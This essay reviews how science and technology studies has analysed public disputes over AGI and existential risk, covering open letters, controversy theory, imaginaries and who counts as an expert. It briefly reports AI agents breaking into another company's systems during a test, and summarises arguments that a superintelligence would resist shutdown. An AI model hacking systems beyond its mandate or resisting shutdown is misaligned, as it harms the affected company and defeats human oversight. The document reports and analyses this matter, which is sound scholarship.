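# How science and technology studies has analysed public controversies over AI's existential risks and opportunities

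## The dispute over AGI and how science and technology studies approaches it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. Researchers and companies dispute the definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", which ties the idea to the labour market. Others define it by reasoning or by the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into academic use in 2002 to cover a long list of hazards, including asteroid impacts and engineered diseases. In the dispute over AGI, it usually means the risk from AI alone.

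Since 2014, and far more loudly since 2023, scientists, company heads and politicians have argued in public over whether AGI would save humanity or destroy it. Science and technology studies (STS) examines how people make, contest and settle scientific knowledge and technologies. Most STS scholars who study this argument leave aside whether AGI will kill everyone, and ask whose views are heard and how the argument affects policy and public understanding.

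Predictions about advanced AI range from prosperity to human extinction. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), a study of essays by company heads, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who in September 2024 placed humanity at "the doorstep of the next leap in prosperity". *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades. MIRI forecasts that artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far beyond human ability, would wipe out humanity if its goals differed from ours: "ASI will be able to destroy us".

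Altman and MIRI both assume that a technology powerful enough to remake or end human life is within reach, and their arguments depend on that assumption. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that both camps also present the technology's path as predetermined. That fits Altman better than MIRI, which asks states to halt or strictly regulate development and to build an "off switch", which would be pointless if MIRI thought AGI was inevitable. Critical AI scholars, whom Oldenburg and Papyshev represent with a text by the Distributed AI Research Institute, reject both camps' speculative futures and prioritise present harms such as surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias.

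### From Good's essay to the extinction statement

The idea predates the companies. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Good stated both the promise and the threat in one sentence, writing that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Oldenburg and Papyshev trace the idea from Good through the writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who presented it as inevitable that machines would overtake human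 intelligence.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, brought the worry to a large audience in April 2000 with an essay in *Wired*, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology differed from nuclear weapons because their products might copy themselves and small groups could misuse them without large facilities or rare materials. He proposed that researchers give up some lines of work.

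Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied the argument that most later warnings draw on. He argued that a superintelligent machine with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and resist being switched off, so people would need to work out how to control it before they built it. In October 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", and in December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Neither man was an AI researcher, which is one reason sociologists later studied celebrity warnings as a separate subject.

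The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols. The letter cited risks ranging from propaganda and the automation of jobs to nonhuman minds that might one day replace humans. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, as well as Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but the leading laboratories did not pause.

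On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton, with whom he had shared the Turing Award, signed too. So did Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the March letter. The wording may partly explain the difference, since the pause sought in March would have set their companies back, while the May statement asked for no particular measure. People building the technology had now stated in writing that it might cause human extinction. Noortje Marres and colleagues later used the term "super-controversy" to describe this feature of the AI dispute.

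By autumn 2026 the heads of these companies were arguing in public about how fast AI should advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) asked for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. The news agency ANI (September 2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, reported that Altman agreed and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, an attack that the evaluation group METR investigated in August. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, reported that President Trump opposed a slowdown, though he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls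 and outside auditors the same month. Whether AGI already existed was also in dispute. The ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported that the model scored 62.7% on a test of unfamiliar problems with the foundation's standard software around it, and 99.9% with software that used features of OpenAI's design. OpenAI announced that its model had saturated the test, but the foundation said that it was not calling the model AGI.

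### Symmetry, interpretative flexibility and closure

STS scholars approached such disputes with tools they had developed by studying controversies in physics. Pinch and Bijker (1984) recount in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* that earlier sociologists of science had studied scientists' norms, careers and rewards, but not the content of science. In 1976 David Bloor, a sociologist at Edinburgh, proposed studying the content as well. The lecture slides for *SOCI 325*, a university course in the sociology of science, list the four tenets of his "strong programme": sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs, be impartial between true and false ones, explain both symmetrically, and accept that the same treatment applies to sociology.

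Symmetry is the rule that an analyst should explain beliefs by the same kinds of causes, whether they are true or false, winning or losing. Pinch and Bijker illustrate it with X-rays and N-rays. The French physicist René Blondlot announced N-rays in 1903, and other researchers reported seeing them too, until an American visitor secretly removed a prism from the apparatus and the observations continued. A historian following the rule would examine training, instruments, reputations and rivalries in both cases, rather than conclude that physicists accepted X-rays because X-rays exist and N-rays because of ambition and national pride.

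The symmetry rule is uncomfortable for every party to the AGI dispute. A sociologist who explains one researcher's fear of extinction by the donors behind her institute must give the same sort of explanation for a colleague who calls the fear nonsense, and who may work for a firm that wants less regulation. What else symmetry requires of an analyst is less clear. Bloor allows for causes other than social ones, while Pinch and Bijker take a stronger position and look for explanations "in the domain of the Social World rather than in the Natural World". The weaker version is enough for studying the AGI dispute, because it lets an analyst trace how people came to believe in the danger without claiming that the danger is only a belief. Defenders of the existential-risk case can still rightly object that a symmetrical study does not try to answer the most important question, which is whether the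 danger is real.

Harry Collins's work on gravitational waves examines why evidence so often fails to end a dispute. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that large aluminium bars in his laboratory had detected these ripples in space-time. Others built detectors and found nothing. Collins (1975), in *The Seven Sexes*, showed why that did not settle the matter. When others fail to reproduce a result, the scientist who reported it can always reply that they did the experiment badly. Experimenting is a skill, and the only direct way to tell whether someone has exercised it properly is to check whether they got the right result. In a controversy, however, the two sides disagree about what the right result is. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

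Interpretative flexibility is the general name for this condition, in which the same evidence supports rival readings. A later review, *The Social Construction of Technology*, traces the idea to Collins and his fellow relativists, from whom Pinch and Bijker borrowed it to study technology. They also treat a technology's design as open while groups see different things in it. The two scores of September 2026 are open to rival readings in the same way. Anyone impressed by the higher score can argue that the standard software hampered performance, while anyone unimpressed can argue that OpenAI's features inflated it. There is no agreed measure of general intelligence to decide between them. Claims about extinction are even harder to settle than Weber's, because there is no experiment to repeat.

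A controversy reaches closure when one account comes to count as settled. The controversy over Weber's waves closed around 1975, and Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, asked how that was possible given the regress. Each negative result could mean either that there were no waves or that the experimenter lacked skill. Then one physicist, Richard Garwin, published an unequivocal rejection of Weber's claims, and others followed with similar statements. The dispute never ended for Weber and his supporters. The fact that a social process closed the controversy does not make the outcome wrong. When physicists did detect gravitational waves, in 2015, the signals were far too weak for Weber's bars to have picked up.

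### Nuclear waste as the model case

Weber's critics were other physicists. Disputes over nuclear power or genetically modified food also involve farmers, mayors and ministers. The standard STS account of such disputes is *Acting in an Uncertain World* (Callon, Lascoumes and Barthe, 2009), whose first chapter begins with a French dispute over radioactive waste.

In March 1987 the prefects of four French departments called local politicians to briefings without explaining the purpose. Officials of ANDRA, the national agency for radioactive waste, told them of a plan to drill at four sites and build an underground laboratory at one of them, with the aim of burying long-lived waste more than 400 metres down. The experts argued that stable rock would make it unnecessary to guess how future societies might behave. Residents, who had not been invited, formed associations. ANDRA assumed they were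 frightened and sent out leaflets. But people remembered official assurances that the cloud from Chernobyl would stop at the French border, and they turned to independent critics of the nuclear industry. They learned from these critics that burial was one of several lines of research, and that officials had dropped others, such as converting the waste into shorter-lived elements, without studying them thoroughly. Poultry farmers in the Bresse region warned that shoppers might stop buying chickens from a district known for nuclear waste, a danger no geologist had considered. Protests grew until riot police had to guard the technicians. In 1990 the government declared a moratorium, and a law of 30 December 1991 postponed the choice, ordered research on three options and provided for regular independent evaluation.

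Callon and colleagues call the setting of such a dispute a hybrid forum, an open space in which experts, politicians and lay people who consider themselves affected argue over technical options. They argue that "controversies enrich democracy" because they reveal options and affected groups that the planners had missed. They use the term technical democracy for politics that deliberately makes room for such debate. Where the parties draw the line between technical and social matters is important, since declaring a question technical takes it out of public debate. Callon and colleagues are also wary of early agreement, and cite a warning by Sheila Jasanoff, a leading STS scholar, that consensus often comes at the expense of silenced opponents. One can object that putting off a decision has drawbacks too, and that in 1991 the waste still had to be put somewhere.

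The same book distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Callon and colleagues reserve "risk" for cases in which a decision maker can list all the options, describe the world each would produce, and assess how the things in that world would interact. Probabilities make sense in such cases. Where these conditions fail, people face uncertainty and need more investigation and debate. By this standard, "existential risk" from AGI is a misnomer, since nobody can list the forms AGI might take, and the percentages researchers give for extinction reflect only how strongly they believe it will happen. Those who offer such figures can reply that governments must weigh the danger somehow, and that putting a number on a belief at least opens it to challenge.

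None of this justifies complacency. Callon and colleagues argue for taking early alarms seriously, including those of "prophets of calamity", because "Cassandra was not always wrong". Their example is distilbène, a drug that doctors in the 1950s gave to women at risk of miscarriage. It did the mothers no direct harm, but the damage to their daughters appeared only at puberty, 15 to 20 years later.

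The French case differs from the dispute over AGI. The waste already existed, people lived above the proposed sites, and the promoters played down the danger while outsiders raised it. AGI has no comparable site, and some of its promoters are among those raising the alarm. Marres (2021), in *No issues without media*, gives a reason to take this difference seriously. She writes that STS scholars have historically analysed controversies over things such as genetically modified food as occasions on which the public questions the role of innovation. In digital industries, a controversy can also benefit the company at its centre. Two years after the scandal over Volkswagen's rigged emissions tests, the company's chief executive told the *Financial Times* that the crisis had worked as "a kind of accelerator" for change. Marres was writing about cars and apps, so applying her point to AGI is an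 inference, but it suggests that a loud public argument does not prove that companies are being held to account. A company head who warns of extinction may be inviting scrutiny, advertising the product's power, or both.

Marres later led the British team of a three-year project on AI controversies, with partners in Germany, France and Canada. The University of Warwick's *Shaping 21st Century AI* describes the plan to map ten years of disputes about AI in research, policy and the media by combining data analysis with fieldwork and workshops. The project aimed to find important disputes that others might have overlooked, so it did not start by assuming that the dispute over extinction was the main one.

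### Imaginaries and expectations

STS also developed its main concept for studying visions of the future, the sociotechnical imaginary, through research on nuclear power. In *Containing the Atom*, Jasanoff and Kim (2009) compared the United States with South Korea. The American government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run out of control and needed "containment". In South Korea the dominant vision was "atoms for development", which the state built into its scientific and political practice. The two countries then responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the anti-nuclear movement.

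Oldenburg and Papyshev call such a vision a sociotechnical imaginary. They quote Jasanoff's definition of imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", which people expect to reach through science and technology. An imaginary is shared and, unlike a forecast, includes a judgement about how people ought to live. The word "desirable" fits Altman's vision more easily than MIRI's, but Oldenburg and Papyshev apply the concept to both. This works if one considers the future MIRI wants, in which governments can stop AI development, as well as the one it dreads. Barkett defends extending the concept from states to companies. He argues that a chief executive's essay can set the terms of a shared future much as a government's science policy does, although no electorate can remove the chief executive.

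Performativity is the idea that a stated expectation can help bring about, or prevent, what it describes. Barkett takes the first of these effects from the sociology of expectations, a branch of STS that studies how promises about technology shape present action. For example, a company head might predict AGI within a few years. Investors who believe the prediction then supply money, engineers choose the field and officials take it seriously, which makes AGI more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton described both effects in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his example of the first, a sound bank fails because its depositors expect it to fail and withdraw their savings. He called the opposite case the suicidal prophecy, in which people hear a prediction and change their behaviour in ways that prevent it from coming true.

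Warnings about AGI can encourage people to build it or persuade them to hold back. The pause letter was meant to have the second effect. Altman's record fits the first. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that December he co-founded OpenAI to build advanced AI safely. Performativity, the capacity of forecasts to change what they describe, also makes the forecasts hard to check afterwards. If governments act on a warning and no catastrophe follows, those who gave it will say the precautions worked, those who doubted it will say there was never any danger, and the outcome will be compatible with both claims.

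## Theories of what kind of controversy this is

In *AI as super-controversy*, Marres, Castelle and colleagues (2024) use "super-controversy" for the dispute over AI because the technology's own backers, including several companies, publicly affirm that it is controversial and harmful. They treat this as the feature that separates AI from nuclear power and genetically modified food, whose promoters assured the public that both were safe and left opponents to identify the dangers.

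### When the backers raise the alarm

Older controversy studies tended to assume that public disputes bring more people into decisions about technology. The assumption held for the French waste plan because ANDRA had played something down, and exposing it gave residents grounds to demand a say.

When company heads announce the danger themselves, outsiders have less to expose. The company heads also present themselves as understanding the danger well enough to manage it, so worried legislators are likely to ask them for advice. Marres and colleagues argue that analysts of AI can no longer assume that controversy widens participation. A dispute can get a lot of attention and still leave most people out. For the same reason, they asked a wide group of British experts which disputes mattered.

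The definition needs qualifying, because AI's backers do not all agree. In June 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called fears of a threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". It is also unclear how new the pattern is. Ballatore and Natale argue in *Technological controversies and the myth of AI* that controversy has helped keep the myth of the thinking machine alive since the late 1950s. On their account, people who argued over whether machines could think were already making AI seem important, whichever side they took.

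Molecular biology offers a closer precedent. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues worldwide to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genetic material from different organisms that several of them used themselves. The following February, researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety conditions under which most of the work could resume. The historian Susan Wright later argued that they had narrowed the question to laboratory safety and left out who should control genetic engineering and for what purposes. Scientists had warned the public about their own technology, and kept much of the control over its rules, almost fifty years before the extinction statement. Asilomar weakens the claim that AI's case is unique, but it supports the suspicion that experts can gain authority by raising the alarm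 first.

### Authoritanization

In 2025 Marres, Christian Katzenbach, Anders Kristian Munk and Anna Jobin developed this suspicion into a broader argument in *On the controversiality of AI: The controversy is not the situation*, the introduction to a special issue of *Big Data & Society* they edited on AI controversies. Human-IST, Jobin's institute at the University of Fribourg, describes the introduction as a rethinking of AI's public life in its announcement, *New publication and special issue on the controversiality of AI* (2025). On this view, controversy may democratise technology, but it may also limit people's chances to take part.

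The editors call the second effect "authoritanization". They argue that AI controversies often display technical authority and restore the ranking of experts over lay people, which disputes such as the French one had upset. The Bresse poultry farmers could contribute what they knew about shoppers. A nurse who reads that AI may cause human extinction may know a great deal about how hospital software fails, but that doesn't help her judge whether some future system would resist being switched off, so she can only decide which experts to trust.

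Public demonstrations of AI display technical authority too. In *Testing 'AI'*, Marres and Sormani (2023) discuss the 2016 match in Seoul between the Go champion Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind. The broadcast showed the players and the commentators but not the control room, and a documentary about the match shows a publicist looking for somewhere to hide AlphaGo's laptop. DeepMind announced on its website that the program had "somehow taught the world completely new knowledge", but later rephrased this. Philippe Sormani, a sociologist and amateur Go player, replayed the famous 37th move of the second game. He found the move very powerful, but in traditional terms already set out in a 1979 Go handbook.

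*A tale of two controversies* (Poletti, Marres and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between "deep" frictions and "wide" controversies, which helps explain why some AI disputes shut people out more than others. Deep frictions arise where people use a particular system, such as image recognition, in a particular setting. They tend to involve organised communities that can show what they stand to lose. Wide controversies, such as those over ChatGPT and other generative AI, spread concern thinly across many subjects and address the public in general. Poletti and colleagues see a shift from deep to wide disputes around 2022 and argue that it makes democratic accountability harder. The extinction statement is about as wide as a controversy can be, since it concerns everyone equally and gives no group a particular claim.

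Generative AI does not always produce wide disputes, however. In May 2023, the month of the extinction statement, American film and television writers went on strike, and limits on AI were among their demands. They were organised workers with a specific stake in generative AI, and in September they won a contract that restricts how studios may use it. Whether a dispute is wide therefore depends at least partly on how people argue about the technology, which they can change.

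### Four relations between a controversy and its situation

In their subtitle, the editors use "situation" to mean the underlying tensions and frictions in society to which a public controversy is, or is said to be, relevant. For example, an argument about a hospital's data deal with a technology company is a controversy, and the hospital's dependence on that company is part of the situation. The editors distinguish four ways a controversy can relate to a situation.

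A controversy may conceal the situation when people argue at length about one thing and lose sight of another. Gobbo, Marres and colleagues, in *The Shape-Shifter* (2026), recall that the comedian Jon Stewart's television programme ended in October 2023, reportedly in part because his plans to discuss AI and China worried Apple, which had commissioned the programme. News about AI was everywhere, yet a technology company could influence which of AI's problems a popular programme would discuss. In the special issue, Lucy Suchman's commentary on the word "AI" and Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge's study of how Canadian newspapers kept AI a "cold" controversy also fit this pattern.

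In other cases the controversy articulates the situation, meaning that the public argument brings out a tension that was hard to see or put into words. In the special issue, *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (Shaffer Shane, 2023) reconstructs a clear example, a dispute over the software that Twitter used to crop pictures. In September 2020 a user posted two very long images with Barack Obama's face at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell's at the other, in opposite orders. The software could show only one face in each preview, and both times it showed McConnell's. Thousands of people saw the post, and many repeated the test with other faces, including characters from *The Simpsons*. Twitter then dropped the software and conceded that it had been wrong to let any algorithm decide whose face people would see.

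Shaffer Shane identifies three things that made this possible. Users and journalists passed the evidence on to people who had never thought about cropping. The test had a simple format that anyone could copy without training. And each result was a picture that still made sense when a newspaper reprinted it. Here lay people produced the evidence and the company changed its product, so authoritanization does not occur in every AI dispute. But the format was crucial, and nobody can post a home-made test of whether a future system will destroy humanity.

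Conversely, the situation can articulate the controversy, when an existing tension gives an abstract dispute its content. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Statisticians then argued about rival mathematical definitions of fairness. Their argument mattered to the public because racial inequality in American courts was an old and bitter subject. Gourlet, Ricci and Crépel's plea in the special issue for a participatory turn in research on AI is another example if it means starting from the troubles people already have.

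Finally, a controversy and a situation may be irrelevant to each other. *Beyond artificial intelligence controversies* (Munk, Jacomy and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for this in the special issue. The team collected just over a million abstracts of scientific articles on algorithms, machine learning and AI from 2011 to 2021. They used software to group terms that occurred together, and read samples from each group to identify its subject. They then searched for 18 issues on which AI was known to be controversial, and checked whether the abstracts presented algorithms as causing or solving the problem.

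Scientists rarely wrote about AI in general and almost never made grand claims about existential threats or technological utopias. They described particular algorithms that solved particular problems, most of which had not begun with AI. Even among abstracts that mentioned fakes, 56% were about detecting them, and the fakes included green tea, ceramics and banknotes. When scientists did present an algorithm as a problem, they usually proposed another algorithm as the solution. The public dispute had little to do with this everyday work. Liebig and colleagues' study of policy documents describes nearly the same separation, with governments continuing to promote AI regardless of the disputes around it.

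### The extinction statement in four readings

The statement of 30 May 2023 can be read in all four ways, and each reading requires different evidence.

Anyone who claims that the statement concealed a situation must first name the situation. A good candidate is the labour behind chatbots. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that a contractor in Kenya had paid workers less than two dollars an hour to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI. The statement warned of a future catastrophe and left out people whom the industry was already harming. Showing that it hid them would require evidence that reporters or officials had taken an interest in data workers and lost it after 30 May, with no better explanation for the change. A rise in talk of extinction would not be enough, because interest in both subjects could have risen together. Internal messages in which signatories hoped to distract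 regulators would show intent but not effect.

On a second reading, the statement put a real tension into words. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were competing to build the technology they were warning about, and any company that stopped alone would fall behind the rest. Letters or interviews would support this reading if they showed that employees feared such a race but found it hard to say so in public until the statement made it possible. So would evidence that other people then used the statement to demand something specific about competition between laboratories. Amodei's call in September 2026 for coordination on the pace of progress is consistent with this reading, but too much happened in the intervening three years to attribute it to a one-sentence statement. The wording counts against the reading, since it mentions neither companies nor competition.

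Alternatively, the situation may have articulated the statement. The statement compared AI with pandemics, and its readers had just lived through one, so even without a theory of superintelligence they could imagine an invisible danger that experts had foreseen and governments had neglected. Interviews in which readers used Covid to explain the danger of AI would support this interpretation. Later events can have a similar effect. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, people who worried about losing control of AI gained an identifiable victim and a sequence of events to examine. If legislators now ask about test environments and access rights where they used to ask about the end of humanity, the attack has made an abstract fear more concrete.

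The writers' strike is a good test of the fourth reading, mutual irrelevance. The strike was under way when the statement appeared, and it ended in an agreement on AI. If records of the negotiations showed that nobody raised extinction, and the people who drafted the statement gave no thought to screenwriting, then the strike and the statement developed independently.

These readings are compatible. The same sentence could have hidden the Kenyan workers, expressed the fears of laboratory staff and made no difference to screenwriters. It makes little sense to ask whether the extinction debate is a distraction without saying from what. The answer depends on which situation the analyst picks, and an analyst who cares most about data workers will tend to conclude that the debate hides them.

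### "AI" as one thing, and participation by invitation

*The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI* (Suchman, 2023) examines the word "AI" itself, which the four relations do not address. Suchman, an anthropologist known for her studies of how people use machines, asks how people came to take it for granted that AI is a thing, however much they argue about what it will do. The label covers face recognition, chatbots, credit scoring and much else. Once people accept that these are all one thing, investors can put money into "it", ministers can draw up strategies for "it", and the success of one technique raises confidence in the rest.

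Controversy strengthens the habit of treating AI as a single object that can act. Critics who call AI dangerous do this as readily as its promoters. Suchman concludes that critics who do not challenge this picture risk helping to reproduce it. She does not deny that the techniques exist and have effects, but she wants critics to say which technique they mean, where it is used and whose interests it serves. Munk and colleagues quote the questions she would ask about any such system: "what is the problem for which these technologies are a solution? According to whom?"

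Even committed critics find it hard to stop treating AI as a single technology. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, took part in the same project as Marres's team. Its *Shifting AI Controversies Conference Programme* (2023) lists an evening panel called "Not my Existential Risk!", with speakers from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and a Canadian civil liberties organisation. The panel's title rejects the extinction debate, but its subtitle still places the discussion "in an Age of AI". Suchman's argument also counts against the term "super-controversy", which groups disputes over courtroom scores, hospital data and chatbots into one dispute over one technology.

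Defenders of the existential-risk case can reply that the singular term "AI" is becoming more accurate. A single model can now write software, draft contracts and tutor children, so a flaw in it may surface in all of these uses at once, and a law on such models needs a name for them. The reply is fair for general-purpose models, but it does not justify using the same word for a program that checks banknotes. Suchman's demand for detail does not favour either side, because an engineer who worries about loss of control also needs to know which system escaped which restriction, and who had set it up.

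People who feel shut out of these disputes often ask for public participation, and companies have begun to offer it. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, the sociologist Mona Sloane, with Moss and colleagues (2020), warned against "participation-washing", in which a developer involves a community mainly to make a system look legitimate. Some involvement is also extractive, because people give time and knowledge and get little in return. In a 2022 version of the paper, Sloane and colleagues distinguished participation as work from participation as consultation. Millions of people work on AI, for example by labelling images, without having any say over it.

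Sloane's commentary for the special issue, *Controversies, contradiction, and "participation" in AI*, carries this concern into the study of controversies. Gobbo and colleagues draw on it when they ask how public engagement can do more than inform and legitimise positions that officials or companies have already formulated. For example, a panel of citizens may be free to discuss how a hospital should introduce an AI system, but not whether it needs one. OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in 2023, when its *Democratic Inputs to AI* programme funded experiments in collecting public views on how AI should behave. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a comment on the programme by STS researchers, concludes that participation "need not, or should not, happen through AI companies alone". The researchers worried that such a prominent experiment would set a precedent for what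 people consider possible, though they did not expect OpenAI to have solved the problem.

The Twitter users chose the problem themselves, without an invitation, and the company had to respond. Sloane's argument suggests that this independence was as important as the number of people who joined in.

### How an analyst can know the situation

An analyst can claim that a controversy conceals a situation only if they know about the situation from another source. Otherwise, the claim means only that people are not discussing what the analyst would like them to discuss.

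Marres and Sormani show how direct observation can provide such knowledge. In November 2017 engineers tested self-driving vehicles in the centre of Coventry. According to the public announcement, the trial would investigate how the vehicles "interact with other road users". Marres compared this with a passer-by's footage, which showed a fence in the middle of the road, safety cones, a guard managing the traffic, and pedestrians who did not quite understand what was going on. The organisers had also installed roadside sensors and repainted markings so that machines could detect them. Marres concluded that the intelligence people attributed to the vehicle came from the whole arrangement, including the guard and fence, and that the trial had disrupted the ordinary life of the street. Anyone can compare the footage with the announcement, and she would have been wrong if the footage had shown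 a vehicle coping unaided among pedestrians.

Sormani had reservations about her method because he thought an analyst who begins by dividing abilities between vehicle, street and people has already decided too much. He preferred to describe how the people present dealt with whatever came up. For example, a passenger on a driverless shuttle bus was admiring how easily it got through narrow places when it stopped for no apparent reason, and the operator remarked that it did this every time. Sormani also pointed out that a disrupted street is still a social situation, so disruption alone does not show that social life has broken down.

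In Coventry, "situation" referred to a street that a camera could record. By 2025 the word covered tensions in society at large, such as the concentration of corporate power, which cannot be filmed. Marres's team relied heavily on expert judgement to study these tensions. In March 2023 they brought 35 people to a workshop in London, including campaigners from Amnesty, officials from the government's Office for AI, staff of the drug company AstraZeneca, artists and academics. Small groups assessed five AI controversies, including COMPAS and a deal that gave DeepMind access to hospital data. Gobbo and colleagues report that the groups judged that power lay with a few actors in all five. The groups thought that experts dominated many of the disputes but not all, so Gobbo and colleagues infer that the dominant power was "not necessarily expert power".

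That inference complicates the idea of authoritanization, because a company can dominate a dispute through money and infrastructure without having the better scientists. The workshop is weaker evidence about the situation itself, because the team chose the five controversies, wrote the background dossiers and recruited participants from people who had answered its earlier consultation. Such a group can show what informed people believe about corporate power, but those beliefs may come from the same reports and arguments that made up the controversies. The workshop also relied on experts to study how experts crowd out everyone else. Gobbo and colleagues reduce this problem by defining expertise broadly enough to include activists and artists, but a defendant scored by COMPAS would have known things that nobody at the workshop did. Company records, court files and fieldwork among affected people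 would be stronger evidence that a controversy hides something.

A controversy can hide a tension, bring it out, draw on it or have nothing to do with it. These four relations cover every case, so no finding could refute them taken together. They are best used as a checklist, so that analysts consider the other three before assuming that a controversy hides a tension.

Munk and colleagues found evidence against the broader claim that AI is deeply controversial. By February 2024, a public database had recorded more than 1,300 incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems. After reading what scientists write, Munk and colleagues conceded that AI technologies as a whole might be "considerably less controversial" than such records suggest. The concession carries weight because Munk is one of the editors of the special issue. The team acknowledges that it also has limits,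 since authors seldom use an abstract to discuss the trouble their work might cause. One article in the collection, which describes software that detects fake smiles, counts as a solution even though many people would object to a computer monitoring their sincerity.

The preprint *Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism* also questions the framework. It treats the public dispute as a displaced political conflict more than a controversy about technology. That would make the search for the right experts to consult irrelevant.

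Authoritanization is the easiest part of the theory to test directly. The editors claim that it happens often, which a few well-chosen cases cannot establish. A researcher could take a set of AI disputes and count who testified at hearings, who sat on advisory bodies and whose proposals officials adopted, before and after each dispute became prominent. If nurses, writers and data workers gained influence in most of the disputes, the editors' claim would be wrong.

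## Histories and fieldwork: who is heard as an expert on AI danger

The claim that AI disputes restore the ranking of experts over lay people leaves open who counts as an expert. When the argument over AGI first reached a large public, the best-known people warning about it were not AI researchers. In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), the STS scholar Vassilis Galanos studies the years from 2014 to 2018 and argues that eminent scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs presented AI as an existential threat although their knowledge of it was questionable. Galanos traces the effect of their warnings on government documents in the EU, the UK and the US, and finds that people with real expertise in AI were largely absent from the debate.

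### Expertise that spreads

Galanos starts from the theory of expertise developed by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans. In 2002 they agreed with their STS colleagues that decisions about technology need more than certified scientists, but asked how many other people should be included. They argued that expertise means nothing if everyone's opinion on a technical matter counts equally, and proposed classifying people by what they can do, regardless of their titles.

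Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, such as designing and training a neural network. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work fluently with the people who do it, without being able to do it oneself. It comes only from long immersion in their company. Collins had interactional expertise in physics. In a test reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions in writing. Seven of the nine physicists who compared the answers could not tell which were the physicist's, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

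The theory can be used to raise people's standing as experts as well as to lower it. After Chernobyl, sheep farmers in the north of England had contributory expertise but no credentials, and government scientists ignored what they knew about grazing on their own hills. Galanos's "expanding experts" are in the opposite position, because they have undoubted authority in one field and the press lets it spread to another. Hawking's work on black holes gave him neither kind of expertise in AI. Musk is harder to classify. He had invested early in DeepMind and co-founded OpenAI, so he had talked with AI researchers for years, but nobody has given him Collins's test.

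In May 2014 Hawking and three co-authors warned in the *Independent* that dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake. Musk's "demon" speech and Hawking's BBC interview followed that autumn. In January 2015 Bill Gates wrote on Reddit that he too was concerned about superintelligence, and Musk gave ten million dollars to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. In October 2016 Hawking opened a centre in Cambridge to study AI's future. In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI threatened the existence of civilisation and that they should regulate it before it was too late.

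Some AI experts were willing to speak. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, wrote the *Independent* article with three others. In January 2015 Hinton, Bengio and LeCun signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked for research on making AI safe and beneficial but did not forecast extinction. Newspapers mostly reported on Hawking and Musk. The absence that Galanos describes is therefore best understood as a finding about whom journalists quoted and officials listened to.

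### What a chronology can show about influence

A chronology of warnings and official documents can rule out some claims of influence, because a speech cannot have influenced a report written before it. If an official report quotes Hawking, its drafters had at least noticed him and thought his name worth using. But a chronology cannot show what they would have written without him. Other events in the same years might also have put superintelligence on a committee's agenda, including the rapid progress of neural networks after 2012 and AlphaGo's victory in March 2016.

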